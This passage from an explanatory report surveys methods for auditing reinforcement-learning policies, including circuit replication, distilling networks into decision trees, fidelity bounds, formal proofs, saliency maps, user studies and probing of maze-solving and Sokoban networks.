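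They recommend extracting at least three circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. They also warn against a common circuit test that keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the discovery method rejected. In their experiments, this inflated the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. An auditor who reads that a circuit reproduces 95% of a model's behaviour should ask which connections the test kept.

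Even if different circuits do the same job, that is reassuring for only some audit questions. Suppose two circuits both reproduce a model's loan decisions, but only one includes a component that reads the postcode. An auditor who found the other might report that the model doesn't use postcodes. A circuit can show one way the model can reach a decision, but not that it is the only way. To check whether the model relies on a forbidden factor, such as postcode, the auditor would still need to change that factor and see whether the decisions change.

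### Shared standards for reviewing the evidence

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of network performed a task. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no warning that the other contradicted it.

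Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms after a paper is published, and can trace which experiments each claim depends on. Guidelines would develop from these discussions. Early examples include the scrambled-weights check, trying several sets of prompts, and reporting the cases where an explanation fails. Lan and colleagues want the requirements to stay minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They cite a precedent from biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information that a report of a gene-activity experiment must contain.

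Guidelines like these would catch careless work. They would do less about the flips Mahale found, because every setting was already defensible and fixing the most influential one removed less than a fifth of them. A standard could go further and fix all the settings. Two auditors would then get the same circuit almost by definition, but their agreement would come from the standard and could hide that a slightly different standard would have produced the opposite statement.

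Mahale's protocol handles this better because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. The provider declares the range of defensible settings, runs them all and reports how many support the filed statement. But a provider that lists only settings it knows will agree will report a modal share close to 1, so the regulator or an independent body should draw up the list before the provider runs the analysis.

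## Replacing a policy network with a readable program

Two auditors who study a network's circuits may disagree about what they found, but if they study a short program, they can both run it on the same input and get the same answer. Researchers have therefore tried to replace policy networks with decision trees or a few lines of arithmetic that choose nearly the same actions. Auditors' conclusions about the program apply to the deployed system only if the program replaces the network or matches it closely enough.

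### Training a program on the network's actions

Researchers make readable programs by distillation, in which a simpler model (the student) learns to reproduce the actions of the trained network (the expert). In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, researchers run the expert, record each state it reaches and the action it takes there, and fit a decision tree to these pairs, treating each pair as independent of the others.

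Cloning has a weakness that doesn't arise with loan decisions. The student's actions determine which states it meets next. Suppose a cloned tree takes over from the collision-avoidance network and turns the aircraft a little later than the network would have. The other aircraft is now closer than it ever was in the recorded runs. The tree was not trained on any examples from such states, so it may well make another mistake.

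Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, dealt with this by letting the student act during training. Their method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Run the expert, record its states and actions, and fit a first student to them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
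4. Add the answers to the data and fit a new student to all of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the student that did best in validation.

To use DAgger, an auditor needs a simulator and permission to query the network in any state. An auditor who has only the operator's logs is limited to methods that learn from fixed records, such as cloning.

DAgger also treats every state as equally important. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced Q-DAgger, which gives each state a weight equal to the cost of the worst possible action there:

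w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward the expert can expect from state s, and Q(s, a) is again the score for taking action a there. Suppose that when two aircraft are far apart, the best advisory scores −1.0 and the worst −1.1. When the aircraft are about to collide, the best advisory scores −2 and the worst −100. The weights are 0.1 and 98, so the second state counts 980 times as much as the first.

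VIPER is the version of Q-DAgger for decision trees. It samples training states in proportion to their weights and fits an ordinary tree to the sample. On a version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a 769-node tree to get a perfect score with VIPER and a 7,967-node tree with DAgger. That advantage may not be general, because Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two methods did about equally well on the original Atari Pong with trees of the same size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

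The weighting makes sense for someone who wants a small tree that performs well, but it can hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose that for some customers every credit limit a policy can set earns the lender the same profit, and that the policy uses postcode to choose among them. Because the choice doesn't affect profit, those states have a weight of zero and VIPER never trains on them. The resulting tree could match the network's profit exactly yet omit the postcode rule. An auditor looking for a forbidden reason should therefore ask for a tree trained without these weights.

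### Agreement per step and agreement over a run

Researchers usually report a student's fidelity per step, but a student with high per-step fidelity can still behave differently from the expert over a long run. If a student agrees with the expert 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches the expert throughout a 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To match the expert throughout 99% of such runs, it would need to agree on about 99.995% of steps.

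Real errors are seldom independent, and a single departure may do no harm. What matters is how much damage can follow from it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for cloning the possible damage grows with the square of the run length. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let ε be the student's error rate in the states the expert visits. The student's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

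T²ε.

A run of T steps with error rate ε contains about Tε errors on average, and an early error can spoil up to T later steps. This limits the average number of spoiled steps to about T²ε. With 200 steps and a 1% error rate, the limit is 400, which guarantees nothing because the run has only 200 steps.

For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved a limit of roughly

uTε,

plus a constant. Here ε is an error rate measured in states that the students themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3, the limit in the same example is 3 × 200 × 0.01 = 6. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. A collision is exactly that kind of error, so the guarantee is weakest for the systems that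 most need one. Q-DAgger's guarantee replaces u with the state weights, which helps if the student is accurate in the critical states.

Total reward is no substitute for fidelity either, because the two measures can rank students in opposite orders. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a run starts in the middle of a corridor. The expert walks left and, one step before the end, turns into a room worth 300 points. One student always walks left, so it copies every move except the turn and earns nothing. Another reaches a prize worth more than 299 points by always walking right, although it copies almost none of the expert's moves.

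Someone who needs a replacement for the expert should choose the student that walks right, but either student would mislead an auditor who wants to know where the expert goes. Evaluators should therefore report fidelity for whole runs as well as single steps, along with the states in which the student and the expert differed.

### Measuring readability with a clock and a file size

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) compares roughly 40,000 policies on 16 tasks, all distilled from neural networks that other researchers had already trained. The distilled policies were linear formulas, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several inputs, and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control problems, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, where the policies received the positions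 of objects instead of the pixels on the screen.

Kohler and colleagues had too many policies for a study with human readers to be practical, so they measured how long a computer takes to choose one action and how many bytes the program occupies. These measures stand in for Lipton's two kinds of simulatability, which concern the work needed for a single output and the total size of the model.

The researchers first had to make the programs comparable. A policy can be written as a single library command that performs many multiplications at once. When they measured policies in that form, those of the same type got almost the same result, regardless of how many parameters they had. The researchers therefore rewrote each policy in plain Python, with every operation written out and run in sequence.

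Their example is a linear policy for MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to leave a valley. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity (positive to the right), the program computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

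| Position | Velocity | Left | No push | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | Push right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | Push left |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.267 | −0.404 | 0.136 | Push left |

From the first two rows, a reader would gather that the program pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which is a sensible way to gain momentum. The third row is an exception, because the car is moving slowly to the right and the program pushes left. The exact rule comes from setting the scores for left and right equal. The program prefers right to left when

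v > 0.0133 + 0.0443p.

At position −0.5, the program switches between pushing left and right at a velocity of −0.0088, so it pushes right even if the car is drifting slowly to the left. Two examiners could easily summarize this program differently, and one might leave out the exceptions. But they could resolve the difference in a few minutes with school algebra, which is an advantage over a circuit.

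No type of program was best overall. Trees took less time per action than small networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network for LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, and a tree for Pong. Simpler policies did not always get less reward, and on Pong only policies that were simple enough solved the game.

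No readable policy solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how long a good policy took to choose an action. This fits the expectation that readable policies are hardest to find for complex tasks, but the Seaquest result may partly reflect the method. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues removed inputs that never change, which cut Seaquest's from 172 to 54, and used trees that compare pairs of inputs. With 64 nodes, those trees matched or beat their experts on six of eight Atari games and got comparable scores on the other two. (Matching an expert is an easier target than reaching a fixed score, because the expert may be mediocre.)

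They also timed a formal check on the small networks. For a randomly chosen range of states, a solver had to prove that the network never picks an action from a given range. Proof time rose steeply for larger and slower networks, as Barceló and colleagues' complexity results would suggest. The researchers left out trees because trees need different software, and a comparison would have partly measured the difference in software. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trees are easier to check.

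### Do these measurements agree with readers?

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. They tested no users themselves, but cite earlier studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Ranking models by time per action matches that result, but ranking them by size in bytes does not, since it sometimes places networks ahead of trees.

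They treat this second result as support too, because Lipton had said that a compact network can be easier to understand than a deep tree. But if a win for trees agrees with the user studies and a win for networks agrees with Lipton, hardly any outcome could have counted against the measurements. The user studies don't all favour trees either. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, weights helped people most on one dataset and trees on the other.

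Time per action and file size may also not match the effort a person needs to understand a program. A processor multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but most people find multiplication far harder, so time per action probably understates how much harder a formula is to follow than a tree. Renaming a variable from "s[0]" to "distance_to_aircraft" makes the file larger but the program easier to read.

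The measurements are still useful for comparing programs of the same type written in the same style. A tree with 30 nodes is almost certainly easier to read than one with 3,000. To show that examiners understand a tree better than a small network, someone would have to give examiners both and score their predictions.

In the 2024 paper, nineteen machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods on how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them and whether it acted for the right reasons. They rated the tree programs highest. They did not have to predict any actions, so the ratings show only which format they preferred.

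### Reasons in the program and reasons in the network

The same paper contains the best argument for reading a distilled policy. One of the six tests in its Pong program checked the opponent's vertical position when it should have checked the ball's. The two positions are 99.9% correlated in ordinary play, so the mistake doesn't show up in the score. But a policy that relies on the opponent's position can fail if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. After Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, the program played the normal game as well as before and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still.

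An auditor who reads the program can report this flaw in it, but can't yet report it in the network. The opponent's position has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's, so the tree could easily have learned to use the opponent's position even if the network it imitates relied on the ball's. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS. The auditor can easily check whether the network shares the flaw by running it against an opponent that stands still.

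A second example from that paper shows that a distilled program can match an expert's every choice without establishing the expert's reasons. The expert was a hand-written rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program chose the same amounts every time, but its tests compare nitrogen with the days since planting, the weight of the grain, the stage of growth and the biomass. Someone reading the program would conclude that the original rule responds to the condition of the crop, although the rule as described depends only on the number of days since planting.

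The paper presents the program as an explanation of the expert's rule and reports that an agronomist found the program's important inputs consistent with sound farming. They may well be, but the rule may have used different ones. In a season when the crop grew unusually slowly, the program could make different choices from the rule.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, distilled policies into linear formulas from a fixed set of recorded runs, so their method could suit an auditor who can't keep querying the expert. The records must include the expert's estimate of what each action is worth. Training has two aims, which are to match the expert's action probabilities everywhere and to favour actions the expert values highly. On a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, adding the second aim to plain imitation raised the average reward and made it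 less variable, but on a version of MountainCar, imitation alone was enough.

They also distilled a policy for trading a financial asset. The expert was a large collection of decision trees, and a standard analysis suggested that most of its many inputs mattered. The linear student amounted to one rule: buy if traders are offering to buy more at the best price than is on offer for sale, and bet on a fall if they are offering to buy less. The rule made a profit in a simulation without transaction costs.

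A market supervisor could learn something from the rule, since it is easy to test on the expert. But it would be a mistake to treat the rule as the expert's whole strategy, because the expert apparently relied on other inputs too. A rule that captures most of the profit may also miss the few trades a supervisor would want to examine.

### ReShap and its user study

SILVER, a method from 2025, uses SHAP scores to build a readable policy. It computes the scores in many states, uses them to find states on the boundary between two actions, and fits a linear formula to those boundary states. It was designed for tasks with two actions and a handful of inputs. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari games by asking the network which action it would take in each boundary state. This gave the readable policies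 very little training data. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, they had 36 boundary states, one for each pair of actions.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the boundary states and trained students on every state the network visited in 1,000 runs. The method still computes SHAP scores, but only to describe the network, not to fit the student. The students are therefore trained by behaviour cloning, which has the weakness that Ross and Bagnell identified.

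The results for LunarLander suggest that this weakness matters. Each figure is the student's total reward as a percentage of its network's, for networks trained with three standard algorithms:

| Training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression does so badly because it treats the action labels as quantities. Firing the left engine is action 1, the main engine 2 and the right engine 3, so when left and right are about equally likely, the student predicts their average, 2, and fires the main engine.

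The tree chose the same action as the DQN network in 78% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73%, yet the logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward as the tree. Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. This is reasonable for a developer who plans to use the student. For an auditor, though, a score twice the network's is a reason not to rely on the student as a description of the network, because the student is plainly doing something different.

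On the two Atari games, the trees nearly matched or slightly exceeded the rewards of the PPO and DQN networks. The A2C networks took the same action throughout, so imitating them was trivial. But the Atari trees are hard to interpret because their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. A typical test is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and a reader can follow that test without being able to tell what feature 13 represents. LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle, which makes its trees far more informative.

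Qian and colleagues also cut each printed tree to three levels to keep the diagrams legible, but measured these reward and fidelity scores on the full trees. An auditor who reads the short tree and cites the full tree's results would combine evidence about two different models. A supervisor can prevent this by requiring that the reported fidelity be measured on the exact program in the file.

The ReShap paper also describes a study in which 50 participants saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would take, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time. A perfect score would show that participants can follow the tree, but the task does not ask them to predict what the original network would do, and there was no comparison group without the tree.

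The study also seems to have used an older tree. Its questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which match the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, where the first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173. The corresponding tree in ReShap starts with feature 13 and a threshold of 0.81. If the study did use the older tree, the participants' answers are evidence about a tree built with the method that ReShap replaced.

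### Proofs about distilled trees

A readable policy has another advantage, which is that software can sometimes prove statements about everything it will do. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this on a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. A tree divides the possible situations into regions and takes one action in each, so within a region the ball and paddle move according to simple linear equations. The proof then goes as follows:

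1. Assume that the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, moving at no less than a minimum speed.
2. Write the tree and the movement of the ball and paddle as linear equations and inequalities for each of the next 40 steps.
3. Add the condition that the ball fails to return to the upper half within those 40 steps.
4. Ask a solver whether any starting position satisfies all of this.

If the solver finds no position from which the tree fails to return the ball, repeating the argument shows that the tree never loses. If it finds one, that position leads to a lost game.

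The tree had 31 nodes and had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The researchers made two separate fixes, adding a rule to the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

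The original network did not have this flaw. An auditor who treated the tree as an accurate copy would have blamed the network for a mistake that distillation introduced. The researchers also note that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws. So an auditor cannot conclude anything with certainty about the network from the proof that the repaired tree never loses.

Their other proofs are also limited. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a tree with a single test achieved a perfect score, and the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. However, that proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step task and uses simplified physics. The researchers also tried to prove that a controller would bring the pole back to rest. Neither the network nor its tree had that property, despite perfect scores, so they distilled a new tree from a conventional controller and proved that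 the new tree did.

The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. They could still calculate how far the inputs can change before the tree changes its action, which took under three seconds for each of five states. A solver for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that this comparison involves two different programs. The network in the test was also not the one the researchers had distilled.

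Proofs also don't require a tree that people can read. For a simulated running robot, distillation produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored about 4% lower than the network. Software might be able to check such a tree, but it is too large for an examiner to read. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that a distilled tree performs poorly when the expert's policy is poorly suited to a tree.

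### When a proof about the tree covers the network

The safest course is to put the tree into service and retire the network. The auditor is then examining the system that makes the decisions, so it no longer matters how faithfully the tree copied the network. The tree must still perform well, and any proof about it still depends on its assumptions. For example, a proof that an aircraft never comes too close to another applies to real flights only if its equations accurately describe how pilots respond.

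If the network stays in service, the auditor needs a limit on how often it departs from the tree, and can get one by comparing the two over whole runs. Suppose the auditor runs the network 299 times from randomly drawn starting states and computes the tree's choice at every step. If the two never differ, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they differ in fewer than 1% of runs. Anything proved about all the tree's runs also holds for any network run in which the two never differ, so the proof covers, with the same confidence, at least 99% of the network's runs under the conditions tested.

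Few distilled policies would pass this test. A tree that agrees with its network on 99% of steps would probably fail within the first few runs, and ReShap's tree for the LunarLander DQN network, which agrees on 78%, would fail almost immediately. For some systems, passing would not be enough. No regulator would accept the remaining 1% if it could mean a collision in one run in a hundred, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million runs without a difference.

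The mathematical limits that come with distillation methods are of less help, because they concern reward. Dispoto and colleagues show that the student's total reward can fall short of the expert's by no more than a term for the value of its actions plus

γ ÷ [2(1 − γ)³] × D².

D is the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most, and γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no policy can earn more than 100. The formula gives 49.5 when D is 0.01 and 198 when D is 0.02, so the limit is uninformative even for two policies that differ by a total of two percentage points in one state. Even a tight limit would not be enough for an auditor, since two credit-limit policies can earn the same profit while treating different customers unfairly.

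A developer could also run the tree alongside the network and let the tree overrule the network only in the situations that the proof covers, such as when another aircraft is close. The auditor would have to check that the switch between them works and that the proof holds from every state in which the network might hand over control. If the tree instead overruled the network whenever they differed, the auditor could rely on any proof about the tree, but the network would have no purpose because the tree would be making every decision.

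## Explaining a policy network without replacing it

Few readable programs match a network closely enough to replace it, so an auditor often has to explain the deployed network itself. Methods such as SHAP explain one output for one input, which leaves out much of what matters in a policy.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. A push may make sense only because of where the box has to be twenty moves later, and a list of the squares that influenced the push would not show that purpose. Each push also affects the boards the policy must act on next. Some policies have a memory, which is a set of numbers carried over from one step to the next, so they may act differently on two identical boards. An examiner who has only a picture of the board may then be unable to reproduce the policy's decision.

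Some researchers try to explain a policy's behaviour to people. Others study its internal activity, which requires white-box access.

### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

A saliency map for a policy that plays a video game from the screen marks the areas that most affect its next action. One way to make the map is to blur a small patch, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Researchers often describe what the map shows as strategy. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a map may highlight a gap through the wall, and an observer might conclude that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels.

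Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how well researchers had supported such conclusions. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

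To address this, they stated each claim in a form that could be shown false: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They then changed the game itself, using versions of Atari games whose state can be edited. This avoids the impossible inputs that removal tests can create.

They tested three claims:

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** If the highlighting reflects the tunnel, it should stay about as strong when the bricks shift sideways. It weakened when they moved left and strengthened when they moved right.
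- **Enemies in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.** Nearby enemies seemed to be more salient than distant ones. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.
- **The score in Amidar.** The number showing the score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed this number in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent earned less reward each time, usually because it died early, but the highlighting barely changed.

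Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring a policy but not for explaining it. The result of the score test is more favorable to the maps than that conclusion suggests. The maps highlighted the score, and the policy did turn out to depend on it, an odd dependence that a developer would want to know about. But the maps couldn't show how the score affected the policy's actions.

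The other two tests measured whether the highlighting changed as expected, not whether the agent behaved as claimed, so they don't establish that the Breakout agent never aims at tunnels. An auditor would test that by moving the tunnel and recording where the ball goes. This requires a simulator but not a saliency map, which is useful mainly for suggesting what to move.

### What people can tell about an agent

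*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people with no training in AI. At 14 points in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group also saw saliency maps, another "reward bars", a third both, and a control group neither.

Reward bars split the agent's score for an action into one part for each kind of reward, c:

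Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

For a policy that sets credit limits, the bars might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Action | Interest income | Losses from default | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | +60 | −45 | 15 |
| Leave it unchanged | +40 | −28 | 12 |

The policy raises the limit because 15 is more than 12, and an examiner can see that it does so despite expecting larger losses from default. In the experiment, the agent chose actions by adding up these parts, so the bars showed part of the actual calculation. This was possible because the agent had a separate network trained for each of six kinds of reward. If an auditor had to estimate the parts for a finished policy, the bars would be a post hoc explanation and might be wrong.

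At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent, which expected penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. This expectation was left over from training, when the agent had sometimes attacked at random. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed the flaw, and no one else did.

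Explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's choices. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other groups combined.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also prefer tasks with checkable answers to ratings, which may change with the wording of the question or the people who answer it. They propose several such tasks for policies, each with a drawback:

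| Task | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict the next action | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about a run of hundreds of steps |
| Identify the agent's overall goal | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Identify its next sub-goal | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Say what change in the situation would alter the action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

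Identifying the goal seems the most useful of these for auditing, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can include an agent with a goal that nobody would approve.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran this test with 100 people and the game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with one of four explanations and chose the agent's goal from the four possible goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

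| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who read the sentence thought they understood the agent almost as well as those who watched the video, but they did little better than chance. When they said they were "very confident", they were right only 20.8% of the time. The figure for reward forecasts also overstates how well participants understood the agents. They scored 50.5% on the agent that was meant to lose lives, because it was the only one with negative rewards, and were close to chance on the other three.

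The most successful explanation was thus a recording of the agent's behaviour. Towers and colleagues had no condition in which people watched the agent play without an explanation, so their study can't show whether the video was better than ordinary observation. A supervisor could run a similar test on credit-limit policies by training one to earn interest and another to avoid defaults. If an explanation didn't help bank validators tell the two apart, it would be a poor basis for a report on a policy's goal.

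### Probes and causal interventions

An auditor with white-box access can look for the goal inside the network. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. To test whether a Sokoban network stores its future moves, a researcher records the activity, g, in many positions and labels each recording with what the agent later did. A linear probe learns a list of numbers, wₖ, for each possible label k, and picks the label with the highest wₖ · g.

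If the probe is accurate in new positions, the activity contains the information, but the policy may not use it, just as a bank's files can contain a customer's age without the age affecting any decision. To test whether the policy uses the information, researchers change the activity and check whether the actions change as predicted, a method called causal intervention.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used interventions to study an unintended goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Earlier researchers had trained a network with 3.5 million weights to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Behaviour alone was enough to reveal this problem. Three distances measured in each maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would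 reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

The researchers looked at one layer of the network with 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose values marked the position of the cheese, then replaced those values with values from another maze. The most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze.

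An auditor could report from this that the 11 channels help direct the agent to the cheese but, as with circuits, could not report that they are the only ones that do. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track it. The evidence would not support a developer's claim that disabling the 11 channels had left the policy unable to pursue cheese.

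### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The most detailed work of this kind concerns a type of network that plays Sokoban well without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. It processes the board three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network forms plans.

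The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe took 32 numbers for the square as input and had 160 weights, too few for the probe to work out a solution by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

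For the intervention, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's numbers for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

g′ = g + wₖ.

An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 90–99% of levels, and edits to a box's route succeeded in 56–81%. Edits with random numbers of similar size succeeded in up to 34% of levels, so some of the effect may come from merely disrupting the short route.

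Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on a separately trained network of the same design, using hard levels instead of hand-built ones. "Best case" in the table means that the edit could produce at least one of the alternative directions:

| What the probe predicts | Hand-built levels: success | Hard levels: average success | Hard levels: best case |
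|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | 90–99% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 49.3% | 82.5% |

An auditor who relied on the first study would conclude that the agent's own route was the easier part of the plan to control, but the ranking reversed in the second study. On the hard levels, the probe for the agent's route predicted reasonably well, with an accuracy score (F1) of 72.3 out of 100. Its weak effect on the actions is a useful warning that a probe can predict well without giving much control.

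The second group's next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests an explanation. It reports that the activity representing the agent's route affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. The hand-built levels for this test had the agent walk to the boxes by one of two paths, while the tests on hard levels included moves where it was pushing one. The studies also differed in how they edited the activity and counted success, so pushing may not explain the whole gap.

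For the 2025 paper, the researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory by hand and found that 59 hold the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will later go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. For the agent's route, editing the channels directly succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for editing through probes.

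From the network's weights, they then worked out how it builds a plan:

1. High values appear in the channels next to boxes and targets.
2. The weights copy these values from square to square, so routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. A wall produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete at a square, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.

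The third step was checked by making the negative values positive. In the channels that hold moves further ahead, this kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases.

An account this detailed can correct a conclusion drawn from watching ordinary play. The agent usually takes the shortest route, so an observer would probably report that it prefers short routes. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shortest. The memory state was artificial and might never arise in play, but the test supports a more accurate description of the policy.

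The account also explains why the network fails on boards much larger than the 10 by 10 ones it was trained on: its plans fade before they reach the target. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 raised the largest size at which it could solve one kind of zigzag level from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. A certifier could use a finding like this to decide where to concentrate tests.

There is less agreement about whether the network searches among plans. Bush and colleagues describe a search from both ends that evaluates routes as it goes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. A year later, the same group described competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. Competent people would have given a regulator different answers about whether this system searches, partly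 because they defined "search" differently.

All this work concerned a network with 1.29 million weights that plays one game. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of its channels or explain how it decides when to switch between boxes. Studying a second network of the same design takes less work, however. They used an automatic method to find similar channels in four more training runs, and it matched their manual labels for the route channels fairly well (an F1 of 73.7 out of 100). That would help an auditor re-examine a policy after routine retraining, but it would not help with a new design.

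### Robots that follow written instructions

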